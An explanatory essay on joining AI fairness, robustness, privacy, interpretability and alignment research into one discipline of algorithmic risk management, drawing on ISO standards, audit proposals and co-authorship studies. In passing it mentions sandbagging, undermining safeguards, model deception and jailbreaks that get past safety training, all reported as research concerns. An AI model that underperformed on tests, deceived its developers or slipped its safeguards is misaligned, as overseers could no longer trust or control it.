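# Joining interpretability, fairness, robustness and other AI safety research into one discipline of algorithmic risk management

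## What are the separate research areas, and what is risk management?

Algorithmic risk management is a proposed single practice for identifying, measuring, weighing and reducing all the harms an algorithm may cause. It would combine research areas that developed separately, including interpretability, fairness, robustness, privacy and alignment, and connect them to the procedures organisations already use to manage other kinds of risk.

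Most of the algorithms at issue come from machine learning, in which a program fits a model to data rather than following rules that a person wrote. Pfau and Jung (2024), in *Engineering Trustworthy AI*, describe the usual method, in which an engineer chooses a data set, a family of candidate models and a loss function that puts a number on each error. An optimisation program then searches for the candidate with the lowest average loss. A model with a low average loss can still make most of its errors on one group of people, fail on slightly odd inputs, or reveal somebody's medical record in its outputs. The engineer may also have chosen a loss function that rewards the wrong thing.

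### Five research areas

Fairness researchers ask whether a system treats people worse because of race, sex or a similar trait. Pfau and Jung cite COMPAS, a program that predicts for US courts whether a defendant will reoffend, and a study that found it disproportionately rated African-American and female defendants as higher risks than white men. A typical remedy adds a penalty to the loss function, so that the optimiser gives up some accuracy to shrink the gap between groups. Many of the measures express group fairness, the requirement that some statistic of the decisions be similar across groups. The simplest is a ratio of selection rates. Write $\hat Y = 1$ for a favourable decision and $A$ for a person's group, with $b$ the group that does better:

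$$\text{selection ratio} = \frac{P(\hat Y = 1 \mid A = a)}{P(\hat Y = 1 \mid A = b)}$$

If a lender approves 30 of every 100 applicants in group $a$ and 50 of every 100 in group $b$, the ratio of the approval rates is 0.6. Equal rates give a ratio of 1. US employment regulators have long treated a ratio under 0.8 as a warning sign. The ratio does not depend on who would have repaid the loan, so some researchers prefer to compare error rates.

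Robustness is a matter of how well a system keeps working when its inputs are unusual, or when an attacker chooses them. For the second case the standard measure is accuracy under the worst allowed change. Let $h$ be the model, $x$ an input, $y$ its correct label, $\delta$ a change to the input and $r$ the largest change that the test allows:

$$\text{worst-case accuracy} = P\big(h(x+\delta) = y \ \text{for every } \delta \text{ with } \lVert \delta \rVert \le r\big)$$

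This is the share of inputs that the model gets right no matter what the attacker does within the limit. For a photograph, the limit might be a shift in each pixel's brightness too small for a person to notice. The usual defence, adversarial training, generates damaging changes during training and teaches the model the right answer on the altered inputs. Testers can't try every $\delta$, so they run the strongest attacks they have, and their figure is too high whenever a stronger attack exists.

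Privacy researchers ask what a system gives away about the people in its data. Differential privacy puts a mathematical limit on it. Let $M$ be a partly random procedure that turns a data set into an output, and let $D$ and $D'$ be two data sets that differ in one person's record. $M$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

$$P(M(D) \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(M(D') \in S)$$

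In words, one person's record can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$. That factor is about 1.1 when $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, about 2.7 when it is 1, and about 148 when it is 5, so the guarantee is strong only when $\varepsilon$ is small. The typical method is to add random noise. For example, a hospital that publishes how many of its patients have a disease can meet the definition by adding noise of typical size $1/\varepsilon$ to the true count. The guarantee covers only what an output reveals, not whether a firm had permission to hold the data. Lack of permission was a large part of the complaint against Cambridge Analytica, the British firm that obtained Facebook users' data and used it to build psychological profiles.

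Interpretability researchers study how a model reaches its outputs. A saliency map, one of the older methods, marks the parts of an image that most affected a classification. In newer work, researchers try to reverse-engineer the model's computation, for instance by finding an internal pattern that seems to represent a concept and suppressing it to see what changes. The area has no measure as widely accepted as differential privacy. Researchers mostly test faithfulness, which is whether an explanation matches what the model computes. For example, if an explanation attributes an output to a component, they delete that component and check whether the output changes. Another test replaces the model's learned weights with random ones. If the saliency map barely changes, it carried little information about what the model had learned.

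Alignment researchers study whether a system behaves as its developers and users intend, including in situations that its training did not cover. A typical method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and further training pushes the first model towards answers the predictor rates highly. A simple measure is the share of comparisons in which people prefer the new model's answers. Researchers also test for particular tendencies. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) mention two from the safety frameworks of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models: undermining safeguards, and sandbagging, which is doing worse on a test than the model could. Ziosi and colleagues also raise the question of whose values a system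 should follow, since a company's staff may differ considerably from the rest of the world.

### The five stages of the risk process

Risk management is older than AI safety research and is mature in aviation, nuclear power and medical devices. Its standards differ in detail, but Ziosi and colleagues find the same core stages in them: planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation.

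In planning, an organisation decides what the system is for, who will use it, who else it will affect, what misuse it can foresee and how much risk it will accept. Some industries set numerical limits on acceptable risk. Ziosi and colleagues give the example of US aviation, where a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing may have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. It helps to set such limits before estimating the risk, because an organisation that has already seen the estimate can choose a limit to fit it.

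Identification means finding the sources of risk, the events they might lead to, the consequences, and the controls already in place. Engineers have structured methods for this, such as the hazard and operability study, in which a team applies guidewords such as "no", "more" and "less" to each parameter of a process and asks what would cause each deviation and what would follow. The results go into a risk register, a running list that should also record the assumptions behind each entry.

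In the analysis stage, the organisation estimates how likely each harmful outcome is and how bad it would be. In evaluation, it compares the estimate with the limits from the planning stage and decides whether to accept the risk or reduce it. Reducing the risk is called mitigation. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft safety standards, ranks designing the hazard out first, adding guards and protective devices second, and relying on information for users last. Design comes first because protection built into it is likely to last, whereas guards can fail and people may not follow instructions. After mitigation, the organisation estimates the remaining risk and repeats the process until the result is acceptable.

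### Two definitions of risk

All of this depends on what "risk" means, which varies by field. According to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), economists sometimes use the word for variability under uncertainty, people in finance may mean uncertainty about returns, and safety engineers mean the probability of an event together with its consequences. In machine learning, according to Pfau and Jung, a model's "risk" is its expected loss, $E[L((x,y),h)]$, where $L$ is the loss function. Minimising this risk means minimising average error, and harm to people counts only if $L$ includes it.

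ISO's general standard *Risk management* (2018), usually cited as ISO 31000, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". An effect is any deviation from what the organisation expected, including a good one such as an unforeseen windfall. The standard covers risks that organisations face. ISO confirmed it in 2023 and is developing a third edition.

The safety guide ISO/IEC Guide 51, the basis for many product-safety standards, treats risk as the combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be. The probability depends on how far people are exposed to a hazard, whether a hazardous event occurs, and whether anyone can avoid or limit the harm. Under the guide, the assessor estimates the risk to the affected user group, with attention to vulnerable consumers, and what counts as tolerable depends on society's current values.

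A company's own risk from an algorithm can be much smaller than the harm the algorithm does to other people. Suppose a lender's scoring model wrongly rejects 1,000 creditworthy applicants a year, and each loses €2,000 by borrowing elsewhere at a worse rate. The lender has a 1% chance each year of losing a lawsuit over this, which would cost it €500,000. If the lender cares only about profit, it will count the lawsuit as an expected loss of €5,000 a year, while the applicants lose €2 million. Ziosi and colleagues note that "risk treatment" in ISO 31000 includes transferring or accepting a risk, neither of which reduces harm. The lender could therefore insure itself against the lawsuit and report that it had treated the risk without doing anything for the rejected applicants.

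ISO 31000 allows objectives of any kind, so a lender may adopt "no wrongful rejections" as one of them, but the protection of applicants then depends on the lender's choice of objectives. The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service, similarly complains that international AI standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisations that use AI, which is fundamentally different from addressing risks to individuals. ISO 31000 does have the advantage of considering a system's benefits, whereas an assessor who counts only harm can always reduce the risk to zero by recommending against building the system.

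Guide 51 also has a serious gap for algorithmic risk management, because its definition of harm covers only injury or damage to people's health and damage to property or the environment. It leaves out discrimination and the exposure of private facts, so applying the guide's formula to fairness and privacy requires a wider definition. One proposal, in *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), defines harm as any adverse effect on health, safety and fundamental rights. This makes measurement more difficult. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that health and safety look fairly concrete as targets for measurement, while fundamental rights bring in more abstract legal ideas such as human dignity. A practice meant to cover all the harms of algorithms still needs something like this wider definition, because Guide 51 omits some of those harms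 and ISO 31000 allows a firm to ignore the people affected.

### Harms, properties and sources of evidence

Pfau and Jung list robustness, privacy, fairness and explainability together as requirements for a designer to meet, which makes sense in a design brief. They would not belong in the same column of a risk register, because they are different kinds of thing.

Bias can be a harm in itself, as when a lender rejects a creditworthy applicant because of her group, or a source of harm, as when it is present in training data that nobody has used yet. Privacy research similarly covers both harms and safeguards. A leak of medical records harms the patients, and differential privacy, a property of a procedure, is a safeguard against such leaks.

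Robustness is a property of a system, and whether more of it is good for people depends on what the system does. Pfau and Jung mention driving systems that failed to detect obstacles such as emergency vehicles, where more robust recognition would have protected people. They also mention facial recognition that picks out members of the Uighur minority in China, which would do more harm if it were more robust. Alignment is also a property, or more exactly a relation between a system's behaviour and somebody's intentions, so a model that faithfully does what a fraudster wants is well aligned with the fraudster.

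Interpretability is mainly a source of evidence. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 papers on AI safety and sorted them into eight types of risk. It has no type for lack of interpretability and puts the interpretability papers under "lack of monitoring", the risk that people cannot see what a system is doing. Fairness has no type of its own either, and privacy violations appear under two types. The sorting reflects the judgement of two reviewers, and their database search, which closed in November 2023, looked for variants of "safe", "robust" and "align", so it could easily have missed a fairness paper without those words. Still, if the research areas are not all risks, we would expect it to be difficult to give each one its own type.

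Opacity creates risk mainly by hiding a model's mistakes. Ziosi and colleagues report that AI risk standards list lack of transparency among the sources of risk, which seems to treat it as the same kind of problem as bias, but they also distinguish hazards from other risk sources. A hazard, such as high voltage, is harmful by nature, whereas other sources create risk only in combination with the rest of a system. Opacity belongs in the second group. An opaque model that made no mistakes would injure nobody, but one that makes them is more dangerous because they go unnoticed. However, a person who cannot find out why a lender rejected her has lost the means to contest the decision, which is arguably a harm in its own right.

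The research areas therefore affect a risk register in different ways. Suppose each row $i$ holds a scenario, its probability $p_i$ and its severity $s_i$. Discrimination and data leaks get their own rows, while poor robustness raises $p_i in many rows at once. An interpretability finding shifts the estimate of $p_i$ or narrows the uncertainty around it, but the true $p_i$ doesn't change until somebody acts on the finding. Fairness also concerns who bears the harm, which the rows don't record. The total $\sum_i p_i s_i$ stays the same if an injury of equal severity moves from one group to another. A separate row for "lack of interpretability" would probably double-count injuries already entered in other rows.

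The measures need the same care. Ziosi and colleagues warn that tests of what a model can do "alone cannot express risk", and this is also true of the three formulas above. An assessor cannot tell from a selection ratio of 0.6 how many people the lender wrongly rejected or how much this harmed them, or from a worst-case accuracy of 40% whether anyone will attack. Setting $\varepsilon = 1$ gives the same privacy guarantee for shopping lists as for psychiatric records. To estimate risk from any of these numbers, an assessor also has to find out how many people are exposed, how often the hazard leads to an event, how badly it harms them and whether they can avoid it.

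## Who has proposed joining them, and how good are the arguments?

*Towards algorithm auditing* (Koshiyama, Kazim and colleagues, 2024) argues for covering an algorithm's different risks in a single audit. A lender, for example, could commission one audit of its scoring model for bias, data leaks and weak spots instead of hiring a specialist in each. The paper defines algorithm auditing as checking and monitoring whether an algorithm is safe, legal and ethical, and formally assuring others that it is. It includes existing research on fairness, robustness, privacy and explainability, which is its heading for most interpretability work. It has no heading for alignment, so the proposal joins only some of the areas that algorithmic risk management would have to cover.

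### One audit for four properties

In this scheme the developers document the system, auditors assess it, somebody fixes the problems, and the auditors then declare whether the system conforms to a standard. Koshiyama and colleagues assign a task to each combination of the four properties and five stages of development, from collecting the data to running the finished system. When the developers choose a model, for example, the fairness task is to consider fairness constraints and the privacy task is to consider differential privacy.

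What an auditor can find out depends on what the company discloses. People often distinguish only "white-box" access, where the auditor sees everything, from "black-box" access, where the auditor sees little more than inputs and outputs. Koshiyama and colleagues distinguish seven levels:

| Level | What the auditor can use | Fairness test | Typical application | Suggested oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
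| 1 | Indirect observation of the process | Checklist | Sales forecasting | Guidelines |
| 2 | The model's responses | Adversarial tests for unfairness | Cyber security | External audit or certification |
| 3 | The real inputs as well | Bias in outcomes | Recruitment | External audit |
| 4 | The true results as well | Bias in opportunity | Credit scoring | External audit |
| 5 | Control of the model's parameters | Stability of the bias measures | Facial recognition | External audit |
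| 6 | The loss function | Trade-off between bias and loss | Algorithmic trading | Internal or external audit |
| 7 | Everything | Review of how developers selected and built the model | Self-driving vehicles | Internal audit |

At level 3 an auditor who knows each applicant's group can compute the selection ratio. To compare error rates the auditor also needs to know who repaid, which takes level 4. A common measure at that level is the average odds difference:

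$$\text{AOD} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(\text{FPR}_a - \text{FPR}_b) + (\text{TPR}_a - \text{TPR}_b)\big]$$

Here TPR is the share of creditworthy applicants the model approves, and FPR is the share of uncreditworthy applicants it approves. The score can be 0 even when the model treats the groups unequally, because the two differences can cancel. Suppose the model approves 60% of creditworthy applicants and 30% of uncreditworthy ones in group $a$, and 80% and 10% in group $b$. The score is 0, although creditworthy applicants in group $a$ are considerably less likely to be approved than those in group $b$.

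In the last column of the table, an outside auditor of a recruitment tool works at level 3, while the company's own staff have full access. The auditors who can find the most problems are therefore the least independent.

Koshiyama and colleagues also warn that improving one property can worsen another. Reducing bias may lower accuracy, and stronger privacy may make it harder to measure a system's effects on particular groups. They say the right balance depends on the use, the jurisdiction, and the organisation's values and appetite for risk, and they give no general rule for finding it. So rejected loan applicants, for example, would have a say only as far as the law gives them one. A joint audit at least lets one team see the conflict, whereas separate specialists could each report an improvement without noticing the conflict.

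The paper surveys methods and does not compare joint audits with separate ones. Some of its authors also have a stake in the idea. They expect auditing to become a new industry, and their affiliations include Holistic AI, a company that sells AI governance and auditing services. Cisco's research centre gave a grant to two of the paper's authors. In a summary on the OECD's AI website, also called *Towards algorithm auditing*, Koshiyama and colleagues add efficacy as a fifth heading and concede that a generalised audit would probably not satisfy either of two laws that require audits. New York City's law on automated hiring tools concentrates on bias, and the EU's Digital Services Act requires something closer to an audit of a platform's processes. A company might therefore pay for the joint audit and still need the specialised ones.

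### One definition of AI safety

Auditors could check for fairness and robustness together while the researchers who develop the tests went on ignoring each other. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, want to change the field itself. They are philosophers, and they ask what it would be best for people to mean by "AI safety". Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A good definition should explain what the field's central research programmes have in common, and it should help to reduce the harm that AI systems cause.
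2. What those programmes have in common is the aim of reducing harm. A narrower definition leaves some of them out, and a wider one lets in projects that nothing unites.
3. The way people define a field affects which projects they fund and which experts policymakers consult.
4. People who choose projects and experts only by how much harm they are likely to prevent will prevent more harm than people who follow any other rule.
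5. Therefore, research should count as AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems.

Under this definition, research on biased lending belongs to the same field as research on AI-assisted terrorism. Harding and Kirk-Giannini conclude that both should appear at the same conferences, that funders should be open to work with no stated link to catastrophe, and that AI companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

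Many researchers instead define AI safety by catastrophic risk from future systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini object that most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models and is relevant to small harms as well as large ones. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text its developers trained it on. Some feared catastrophes, such as permanent political disempowerment, are larger versions of harms researchers already study.

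A defender of the catastrophic definition could count any experiment as AI safety research if its results will carry over to future systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that two teams might then run similar experiments, but only the team already worried about catastrophe would present its work in a way that qualified. They also fear that companies could use the narrow definition to talk about safety while resisting effective regulation.

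These are good reasons not to limit the whole field to work on catastrophic risk. They are weaker reasons not to have a specialised branch for it, since doctors can agree on what medicine is and still hold separate conferences on cancer. Harding and Kirk-Giannini mean their argument to apply to any separate discipline for existential risk, whatever its name, but the overlaps they describe seem to justify regular contact between researchers more than ending specialisation.

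They also reject the idea that AI safety is a branch of safety engineering, if this means that research counts only when it uses engineering methods such as hazard identification and risk analysis. That definition would exclude proposals to license large models and philosophical work on whether intelligent agents would tend to seek power. It might also be poorly suited to harms from autonomous AI, which they think have no analogue in traditional safety engineering.

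This objection matters for algorithmic risk management because the engineering methods they list closely match the stages of the risk process. Someone could accept everything Harding and Kirk-Giannini say about joining the areas and still deny that risk management should define the result. A risk manager could answer that theorists supply hazards for the identification stage. Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe much non-empirical research as an attempt to identify potential harms, which others can then assess in real systems. On that view, an organisation can use the theory in its risk process without asking the theorists to work like engineers.

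### Safety with security, and three subfields that seldom talk

Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) make a looser proposal in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*. They would keep safety and security as distinct disciplines but require risk managers to cover both. They define safety as preventing a system from harming the world around it, and security as protecting the system from malicious people. The two overlap, since an attacker who compromises a system can make it cause harm, but specialists reason about them differently.

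Safety researchers can often estimate the probability of an accident from past data. But an attacker looks for rare failures and triggers them on purpose. A risk register could therefore list the same fault twice, with a probability of one in a million per use for accidents and close to 1 for an attacker who knows of it.

The difference also helps explain a dispute about jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safety training. Critics say the bomb-making advice people extract this way is too naive to be dangerous. Qi and colleagues answer that a security specialist would still count a successful jailbreak as a security failure, because the same weakness in a more capable model could allow much more damage. They recommend judging safety training separately for ordinary users and for attackers. Training that prevents a lot of accidental harm is useful even if a determined attacker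 can get around it.

Qi and colleagues largely leave the fairness and privacy communities out of their comparison. Andrus, Dean and colleagues (2021) compared AI ethics and AI safety more fully in an earlier paper, *AI Development for the Public Interest*. They traced the histories of AI safety, fair machine learning and "human-in-the-loop autonomy", their term for research on robots, automated vehicles and similar systems that must work around people. They found that AI safety researchers organised their work around the danger of extinction, fairness researchers around inequality, and autonomy researchers around accidents. The technical work overlapped substantially, but the groups hardly discussed it with each other.

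They propose changing graduate training so that students work in clinics like those in medical and law schools, where they would deal with clients over a long period and learn to question the assumptions in their own methods. This would join the areas much less tightly than a single audit or field would, but it would be easier to try because the three groups wouldn't have to agree on a measure of harm.

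### Do the claimed benefits hold up?

Harding and Kirk-Giannini's main practical claim is that a joined field would set its priorities on merit. Let $h_j$ be the harm that project $j$ would prevent with a given grant, $U$ the set of all projects, and $C$ the smaller set aimed at catastrophes. Then

$$\max_{j \in U} h_j \ \ge\ \max_{j \in C} h_j$$

because a funder with the longer list can always pick the best project on the shorter one. Real funders have only estimates of $h_j$, however. Suppose a fairness project would prevent 100 units of harm and a project on loss of control would prevent 150, but a funder puts the loss-of-control project at 50 because nobody can check its results yet. If free to choose either, this funder will pick the fairness project, and will prevent less harm than a funder who may support only work on catastrophes. If funders overrate the loss-of-control project instead,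 a rule that reserves money for present harms could do better.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that research on existing systems is easier to assess, which suggests that the errors will be unevenly spread. Their argument therefore works well where funders can compare projects with reasonable accuracy. Elsewhere, a joined field might do better to reserve some money for work that is hard to assess.

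Another possible benefit is less duplicated work. The grid that Koshiyama and colleagues drew up is a little discouraging on this point, because none of its 20 tasks appears under more than one property. The savings would come mainly from negotiating access and documenting the system once instead of four times. The tests overlap more when an auditor can control the model's parameters. An auditor who changes the parameters and reruns the model can record how its predictions, explanations and bias measures shift, so one experiment would serve three of the four properties.

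A joined practice might also catch risks that fall between areas. Qi and colleagues imagine academics who call for rules on "AI safety" and assume the term includes security, while policymakers who use it more narrowly write rules that leave security out. Their real examples are more mixed. A safety programme of the US National Science Foundation excluded research on securing systems against adversaries, but DARPA, the US defence research agency, had its own programme for such research, so the work was still done despite the split.

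The jailbreaks are better evidence of a gap. Developers trained models to refuse harmful requests, and researchers who thought like attackers then easily got round the training. A team with both kinds of specialist might have noticed the problem earlier, though it might not have found a defence.

Finally, the areas could share evidence. Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that researchers doubt whether tests of behaviour alone can show whether a model is deceptive. The same doubt arises for some kinds of discrimination, where it matters how a model reached a decision as well as what it decided. Interpretability methods could help with both, though the areas can share methods more easily than results. Researchers who find out how a model uses an applicant's sex, for example, learn little about whether it would deceive its developers. Pooled evidence can even mislead, as when an assessor uses the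 failure rate among ordinary users to estimate what an attacker could achieve.

### Reasons to keep the areas apart

Separate research communities can preserve different methods. Qi and colleagues give an example from image recognition, where Hendrycks and Dietterich found in 2019 that a defence could fail against attackers yet make a classifier much better at handling ordinary distortions. If everyone had judged defences only by how well they resist attackers, researchers might have discarded this one. Harding and Kirk-Giannini can reply that their definition allows any method, and that they rejected the engineering definition partly for this reason. That addresses the concern about definitions, but they also want shared conferences, where a common pool of reviewers could gradually impose one standard of good work. Joint audits and funding carry less of this risk because researchers can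 still publish in their own venues.

In a merged field, the better-funded side might also set the agenda. If a company combines its ethics and safety teams, for instance, whoever leads the new team can move people from one kind of work to the other. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that political discussions should include experts on both social and catastrophic harms, but they propose nothing that would make the stronger side comply. Keeping the fields separate would not remove the imbalance either, since a minister could still listen mainly to the richer one. Guaranteeing each side a fixed share of seats or money would protect the weaker side more directly.

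The AI Now Institute, a policy research group, raises the related objection that audits may entrench the tech industry's power and draw attention away from more structural responses, and that they place most of the burden of holding companies accountable on those with the fewest resources. This applies as much to a separate bias audit as to a joint one, so it mainly concerns who controls and pays for audits. Still, a joint audit could make the problem worse, because a company could use one certificate to answer every critic.

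The argument from distraction is that talk of distant catastrophes takes attention and money from people whom AI systems are harming now. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh come close to making it. They say that recent discussion has concentrated on existential risk and has perhaps overshadowed decades of work on making systems reliable. They think this could exclude researchers who approach safety from other angles, give the public a false picture of the field, and turn people who doubt the existential predictions against safety measures in general. They want to broaden the field, which they expect to bring in more people and funding, without reducing work on existential risk.

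If they are right about the funding, the two sides are not dividing a fixed sum, and the distraction argument is much weaker. But their evidence is a review of published papers, which shows that safety research already covers many ordinary problems but cannot show whether interest in catastrophes reduced the money or attention that present harms received.

People who worry most about catastrophes fear the opposite, that a broad field would neglect catastrophic risks. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer that work on these risks would lose only its automatic priority and would still come first if it prevented the most harm. But they suspect it would not come first, so their answer is unlikely to reassure people with this fear.

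The objection from justice is harder to meet. More testing would not answer a citizen who thinks the police have no right to use facial recognition on a crowd, however accurate and even-handed the system is. Andrus and colleagues describe two mistakes that engineers make with such claims. In the "formalism trap", the mathematics leaves out something important about the human context, such as whether the procedure was fair. In the "solutionism trap", designers believe that technology alone can solve a political problem. Researchers may also apply a fairness method from lending to decisions about holding defendants before trial, although the two institutions differ greatly.

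Harding and Kirk-Giannini largely concede the point. They place questions of power and legitimacy outside their definition, and say that accountability serves mainly to give justice to people whom AI has harmed. Since they allow one piece of research to belong to several disciplines, a fairness researcher could contribute to a joint risk assessment and still ask who should have the power to decide. Andrus and colleagues suggest that researchers begin by asking whether a technical solution is worth designing at all. An organisation could ask this at the planning stage of its risk process, but it would have to be willing to abandon the project. Otherwise it could use a good audit result to avoid the political argument.

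### Critch's ratings of research areas

Even people with the same goal may have reasons not to pool the areas. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, Andrew Critch (2020) rated ten areas by how much contributions to them would help prevent human extinction or something comparably bad. He gave interpretability and accountability 8 out of 10, fairness 6, and robustness to unfamiliar conditions 1, though he calls the scores entirely subjective. Preference learning, which includes the training from human comparisons that alignment researchers use, also got 1.

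He gives the low scores because, he argues, companies will pay for this research anyway, since they need products that work reliably and do what customers want. Progress in it also lets them release powerful systems sooner. He rates fairness and interpretability highly because a government can more easily demand that systems be fair or open to inspection once researchers have shown that this is feasible.

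Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, disputed the low scores in the comments under Critch's post. The disagreement turns on how companies decide when to release a system. Let $R$ be its reliability and $S$ its speed. Critch assumes that a company releases the system when

$$R \ge X$$

for some fixed standard $X$. Better robustness research then brings the release date forward, and the system is no more reliable on that date than it would have been. Christiano thinks companies weigh several qualities together, so that the rule is more like

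$$R + S \ge Y$$

If $Y$ is 10, a company might have released a system with a reliability of 4 and a speed of 6. After progress on robustness, it might choose a reliability of 6 and a speed of 4, and the public would get a safer product. Critch replied that reliability matters so much in real decisions that he can treat it as the only factor. Neither offered data on past releases, which would be the obvious way to check.

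The high scores are also open to question. Daniel Filan, another commenter, objected that public demands for accountability can be unjust or ineffective. For example, an industry may capture its regulator and end up with rules that favour established firms over newcomers. Research that helps meet such demands would do little for safety.

Someone who shared Critch's goal and his scores would not want a joint fund to spread its money evenly, because much of it would go to work that Critch thinks companies will support without help. They would also have little reason to defend the present boundary between AI ethics and AI safety. Critch scores fairness, a central topic in AI ethics, well above preference learning, and he hopes more people concerned about extinction will study it.

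His scores also cover only one kind of harm, extinction. Robustness rates 1 out of 10, but it would presumably rate much higher for preventing crashes by driving systems that fail to recognise an emergency vehicle. To rank the areas for all harms at once, a joint fund would first have to decide how many avoided crashes are worth as much as a small reduction in the risk of extinction. Even people who agree on the goal may disagree about the areas. Dan Hendrycks, co-author of a series of posts called *Pragmatic AI Safety*, also considers research areas from the perspective of existential risk, and he includes robustness against attackers in his list.

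## How separate are the research communities, and what keeps them apart?

The proposals to join the research areas assume that researchers now work largely apart. Two studies from 2026 tested this for AI ethics, which mainly studies injustice and present harms, and AI safety, which mainly studies failures, misuse and loss of control of capable systems. One examined co-authorship, and the other examined whether papers in one field discuss the other field. Both report a wide gap, though it looks narrower on a close reading than in their headline figures.

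### Who writes papers with whom

For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2026) collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They kept papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to discard those whose main topic was neither safety nor ethics. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

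They sorted the papers by the share of matching keywords that came from the safety list:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{safety matches}}{\text{safety matches} + \text{ethics matches}}$$

A score of 1 means a paper matched only safety keywords, 0 means it matched only ethics keywords, and anything in between counts as mixed. Each author also got a score based on all their papers together.

| | Papers | All authors | Authors with two or more papers |
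|---|---|---|---|
| Safety only | 44.6% | 46.5% | 27.0% |
| Ethics only | 45.9% | 35.1% | 22.0% |
| Mixed | 9.5% | 18.3% | 51.0% |
| Number in the data set | 6,442 | 20,690 | 4,564 |

Roytburg and Miller then drew a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, linking any two who had co-authored one. Their main measure is homophily, the share of links that connect two authors from the same field. It was 83.1%. If the fields were equally large and people chose co-authors at random, we would expect about 50%, so authors do prefer to work within their own field. Of the links that involve a safety author, 73.5% lead to another safety author. The equivalent share for ethics is 68.2%.

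Roytburg and Miller interpret the 83.1% as collaborations between authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics". This is hard to reconcile with their own table, where 51% of the authors in the network are mixed. A safety-only author and an ethics-only author cannot have written a paper together in this data set, because that paper would have had to match keywords only from the safety list and also only from the ethics list. Every link between the fields must therefore involve at least one mixed author.

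The paper doesn't explain how mixed authors enter the calculation, but its three percentages offer a strong hint. Suppose Roytburg and Miller assigned every mixed author to one side or the other. Let $S$ be the number of links within safety, $E$ the number within ethics and $C$ the number that cross. Then

$$\frac{S}{S+C} = 0.735 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{E}{E+C} = 0.682$$

For every 100 crossing links, there must be about 277 links within safety and 214 within ethics. Overall homophily should then be

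$$\frac{277 + 214}{277 + 214 + 100} \approx 83.1\%$$

which is exactly the published figure. If the mixed authors had formed a third group, the match would be a coincidence.

On this reading, someone with nine papers on fairness and one on jailbreaks probably counts as an ethics researcher, and a paper she writes with a similar colleague counts as a collaboration within ethics. So the 83.1% means that people who lean towards one field mostly work with people who lean the same way, though some of them may also work in the other field.

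The 51% may exaggerate in the opposite direction. The safety keywords, listed in an appendix to Roytburg and Miller's 2025 preprint, include "explainability", "testing" and "validation", so a fairness paper could easily match one without having much to do with AI safety. Authors with more papers also have more chances to match both keyword lists. Only about 9% of authors with a single paper are mixed.

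Roytburg and Miller next removed the authors with the most co-authors and measured homophily again. It rose to 85.8% without the top 100, 89.7% without the top 200 and 90.7% without the top 400, who make up about 9% of the network. The best-connected authors therefore account for a disproportionate share of the links between the fields.

Roytburg and Miller traced the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers and found the best-connected 5% of authors on 88.1% of them. Their abstract attributes over 85% of the bridging connections to 5% of papers, but the results count authors. They conclude that contact between the fields is fragile, but the concentration is mostly a feature of co-authorship in general. Most chains in a large network run through a few hubs, whatever the network is about. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random among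 the same authors, the top 5% were still on 86.4% of the chains, so the divide between ethics and safety adds less than two percentage points.

Their measure of distance is better evidence of a gap, though the gap is modest. 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are within five co-authorship steps of each other, compared with an expected 21.5% if the field labels were random. The preprint's appendix gives the same figure within each field: 23.6% for pairs of safety authors and 15.0% for pairs of ethics authors. An ethics researcher is therefore slightly more likely to be within five steps of a randomly chosen safety researcher than of another ethics researcher. Ethics may be a more loosely connected community, which would make its researchers look distant from everyone.

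To tell whether 83.1% is unusual or roughly what specialisation always produces, we would also need the same measures for two other neighbouring fields, such as computer vision and language processing. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that co-authorship does not capture other kinds of intellectual exchange. Researchers can read and use each other's work for years without writing a paper together.

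### Four modes of engagement

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, whose earlier review sorted safety papers by type of risk, looked at the content of papers instead. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), they assembled 3,555 papers from the two fields and scored each from 1 to 4 on two scales. Engagement is how directly a paper discusses the other field's positions, or the tensions between the fields. Integration is how far it brings the concerns of both fields into one framework. A score of 3 or 4 counts as high, which gives four modes:

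| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 | 1.48% | 0.34% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 72 | 1.36% | 2.71% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 | 1.19% | 2.14% |

The table leaves out 19 papers whose full text was not available online. A confrontational ethics paper might argue that fears about loss of control assume AI systems work much better than they do. A paper in the coexistence group connects the concerns of both fields but doesn't address their disagreements. A bridging paper might take a method from alignment, such as training on human feedback, and use it to study whose values a system should follow.

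Overall, 95.4% of AI ethics and AI safety papers are classified as disengaged from the other field. It is never mentioned in 75% of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers. Confrontation is rare among the papers that do mention it, at 5.5% of those ethics papers and 0.9% of those safety papers.

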